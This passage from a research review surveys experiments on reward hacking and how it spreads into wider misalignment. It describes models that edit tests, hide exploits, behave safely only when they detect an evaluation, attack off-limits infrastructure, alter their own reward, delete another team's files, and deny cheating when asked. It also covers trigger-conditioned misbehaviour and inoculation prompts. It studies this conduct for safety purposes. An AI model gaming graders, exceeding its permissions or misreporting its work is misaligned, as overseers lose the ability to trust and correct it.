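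In a comparison of only a few runs, Golechha and colleagues also found that a model trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. It was also less misaligned elsewhere than a model trained without the penalty. The penalty may have favoured a memorised routine over deliberate cheating, or the misleading reasoning may have made misalignment harder to detect. The worry for RLHF, which usually includes such a penalty, is that keeping a model near its base policy may make its reasoning look more honest than it is.

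### Permission to cheat

If the meaning of an exploit matters, developers might change that meaning without stopping the model from using the exploit. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers train the model with a prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, then remove that prompt after training. One of the prompts that Jose and Stastny took from MacDiarmid's experiment includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

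In both experiments, models trained this way still learned to hack but were much less misaligned elsewhere. In the Llama experiment, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. This is good evidence for the character account, because the exploits and rewards were the same with and without the prompt, and the only difference was whether a well-behaved assistant might have used those exploits.

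Inoculation prompts do not always reduce misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on the smaller Olmo model, misalignment on the blackmail and framing tests was highest with inoculation prompts. They used a KL penalty in these runs, and their later experiments suggested that the penalty reduces misalignment, so there may have been less for the prompts to prevent.

Dubiński and colleagues found a different limit when they used supervised fine-tuning to train models on insecure code, obvious lies or answers in the persona of Hitler, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions, but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training text came from the model itself or included reasoning, both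 of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama in advance that reward hacking was acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults, then ran the usual reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt. The documents seemed to have the intended effect on Llama's responses, which described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of the model's own exploits. But after Llama learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not been trained on the documents.

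They suspect that the documents, which were supposed to break the association between hacking and misalignment, strengthened it instead. To test whether documents could create a new association, they wrote another set in which reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Llama cited consequences to justify its moral judgements much more often after reading these documents and then learning to hack, but not after either step alone.

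These results come from one model in one environment, and the first set of documents had already made the model more misaligned on the blackmail test before it learned to hack. They still cast doubt on using a model's stated beliefs to predict how training will change it, because Llama's answers described hacking as compatible with good behaviour, yet learning to hack made its behaviour worse.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

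A model trained mostly on good behaviour can still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the bad examples in its training data. This matters because companies rarely train a model only on bad examples, and any that slip through are mixed with many more good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

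The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to answer as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations did not remove the misalignment on prompts that resembled code.

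This result partly fits both explanations. The model behaves badly in a broad range of ways, as if it had learned an unscrupulous character, but only when the context includes some reminder of the training tasks, as if it had learned a routine. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas.

Learning to exploit a reward also affects what RLHF can repair. As Dubiński and colleagues note, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to hack its reward was still misaligned in certain contexts after RLHF. Diverse safety training with RLHF was one of the measures that did work. The range of contexts that later training covers therefore seems to matter more than whether there is later training at all. If raters judge only ordinary conversations, their ratings don't train the model to change how it behaves as an agent working on code. For any context that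 later training leaves out, this supports premise 4 of the general argument, that later training does not correct the error.

### Learning to please the grader

Learning to cheat also changed other behaviour in models from Redwood Research, which were trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests and learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues used these models to check their method of changing a model's beliefs about its grader. On short Python problems where the grader favoured either compact expressions or loops, the training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the favoured style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

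None of the documents used in the test mentioned editing test files, and a preference for compact expressions is unrelated to that exploit. The cheating version seems to have learned a more general tendency to match graders' preferences. The same kind of training raised the shift much less for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster. The cheating versions also shifted further towards the grader's preferences on most of the other coding tasks.

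*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, trained models in four small environments, each with a different loophole. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be right, to copy text that an automatic metric favoured, and to alter a score that the environment left exposed. Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved, so they would not have revealed the problem.

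Some of these strategies transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from one model to others trained on its outputs, and in several cases they lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them. The researchers built the loopholes deliberately, but two are familiar from RLHF, where a reward model may favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and a chatbot may learn to behave well only when it seems to be under evaluation.

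Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. They gave the model synthetic documents about what reward models prefer, and it came to exploit reward-model biases that it had not been trained to exploit. Fixing the biases that a policy already exploits may therefore not be enough if the policy has learned to look for others.

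This is the closest of these experiments to RLHF, because the exploits were answers that a reward model wrongly favours. It shows that what a language model has learned about reward models can affect its behaviour. The researchers supplied that information, so the experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. But pretraining text includes research on length bias and sycophancy, so a chatbot could in principle learn similar information without anyone intending it.

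On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on a much larger scale. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. In one simulated security test, the model was told that its internet access was real and that targets outside the exercise were off limits. It attacked third-party infrastructure anyway, after describing that infrastructure as real. The checkpoint it was trained from never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to alter its own reward function, and it tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons.

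In tests with no clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not have earned a high score, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage or reward-seeking beyond the task at hand. A thoroughly unscrupulous character would not behave this way. When the model did misbehave, its reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score, which fits the third explanation best.

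The models in the 2025 experiment did sabotage research, and the difference may come from the variety of the training environments. Pursuing the grader's approval helps in all 80 environments, while a particular exploit helps in only a few, and training is less likely to produce a villainous character if a simpler motive accounts for every reward. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of environments.

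Anthropic did the research after several of its models gained access to real computer systems without permission during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The reward-hacking model did similar things in simulation, so reward hacking during training is a plausible cause. But the researchers chose training environments with faults that Anthropic normally tries to find and remove, so the experiment cannot show how much reward hacking contributed to the behaviour of models trained in the usual way.

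For RLHF on ordinary conversations, both explanations suggest a milder effect. The usual exploits are long answers, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Many well-meaning people write this way, so rewarding it should do less to favour an unscrupulous character than rewarding faked test results. A policy that pursued high scores from a reward model would mostly write pleasing answers, and would have few opportunities to do anything worse until it could act as an agent. No experiment covered here has trained a policy only on these conversational exploits and then tested it for sabotage or blackmail.

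### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads because training changes a model's character, good behaviour should spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations to test traits such as honesty, humility about what one knows, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Some, for example, test whether a model admits uncertainty when overstating a scientific result would be easier. They mixed a small number of these conversations into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training.

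The model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice that the training had not covered. When the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, it still improved on reward hacking and deception. When they left out conversations about health and science, it still gave better answers about health. Conversely, OpenAI had earlier found that training a model on bad health advice made it broadly misaligned.

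The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice did far less damage to its behaviour outside medicine. That last comparison is less informative because the other model had had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work must separate the effect of the beneficial conversations from that of reinforcement learning in general.

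This experiment resembles normal chatbot training more closely than most experiments on reward hacking do, because it used a realistic mixture of data and did not first teach the model about the target behaviour through synthetic documents. It suggests that rewarding honesty in a few areas during RLHF can improve behaviour in many others. That would weaken premise 2 of the general argument, that training does not single out the intended goal.

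The benchmark results could also mean that the model learned that graders like honesty. Such a model would improve on tests of honesty, in health or any other area, because every benchmark has a grader. This matters because the model in the August experiment behaved well in many tests but badly where it expected cheating to be rewarded. Changing what the beneficially trained model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would be one way to test this explanation.

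### How often released models cheat

Tests of released models show the results of developers' usual training, safeguards included, rather than what training can do in experiments with models built to misbehave. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup, as Højmark and colleagues report. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

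The newest models do much better on some tests. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan released results for 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example of cheating, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

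OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on reinforcement learning, yet their models took the seven best places, so frequent cheating is evidently not an inevitable result of the method. But we can learn little from low rates about whether hacking spreads once a model has learned it, because a company that removes hackable environments from training would reduce both the cheating and anything that follows from it. In its September 2026 assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic described renewed efforts to remove such environments and warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

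The rates also depend on how difficult and recognisable the test is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that almost never took a shortcut on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study that took a couple of days, added one line to the prompt of an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring was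 unintentionally flawed, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured.
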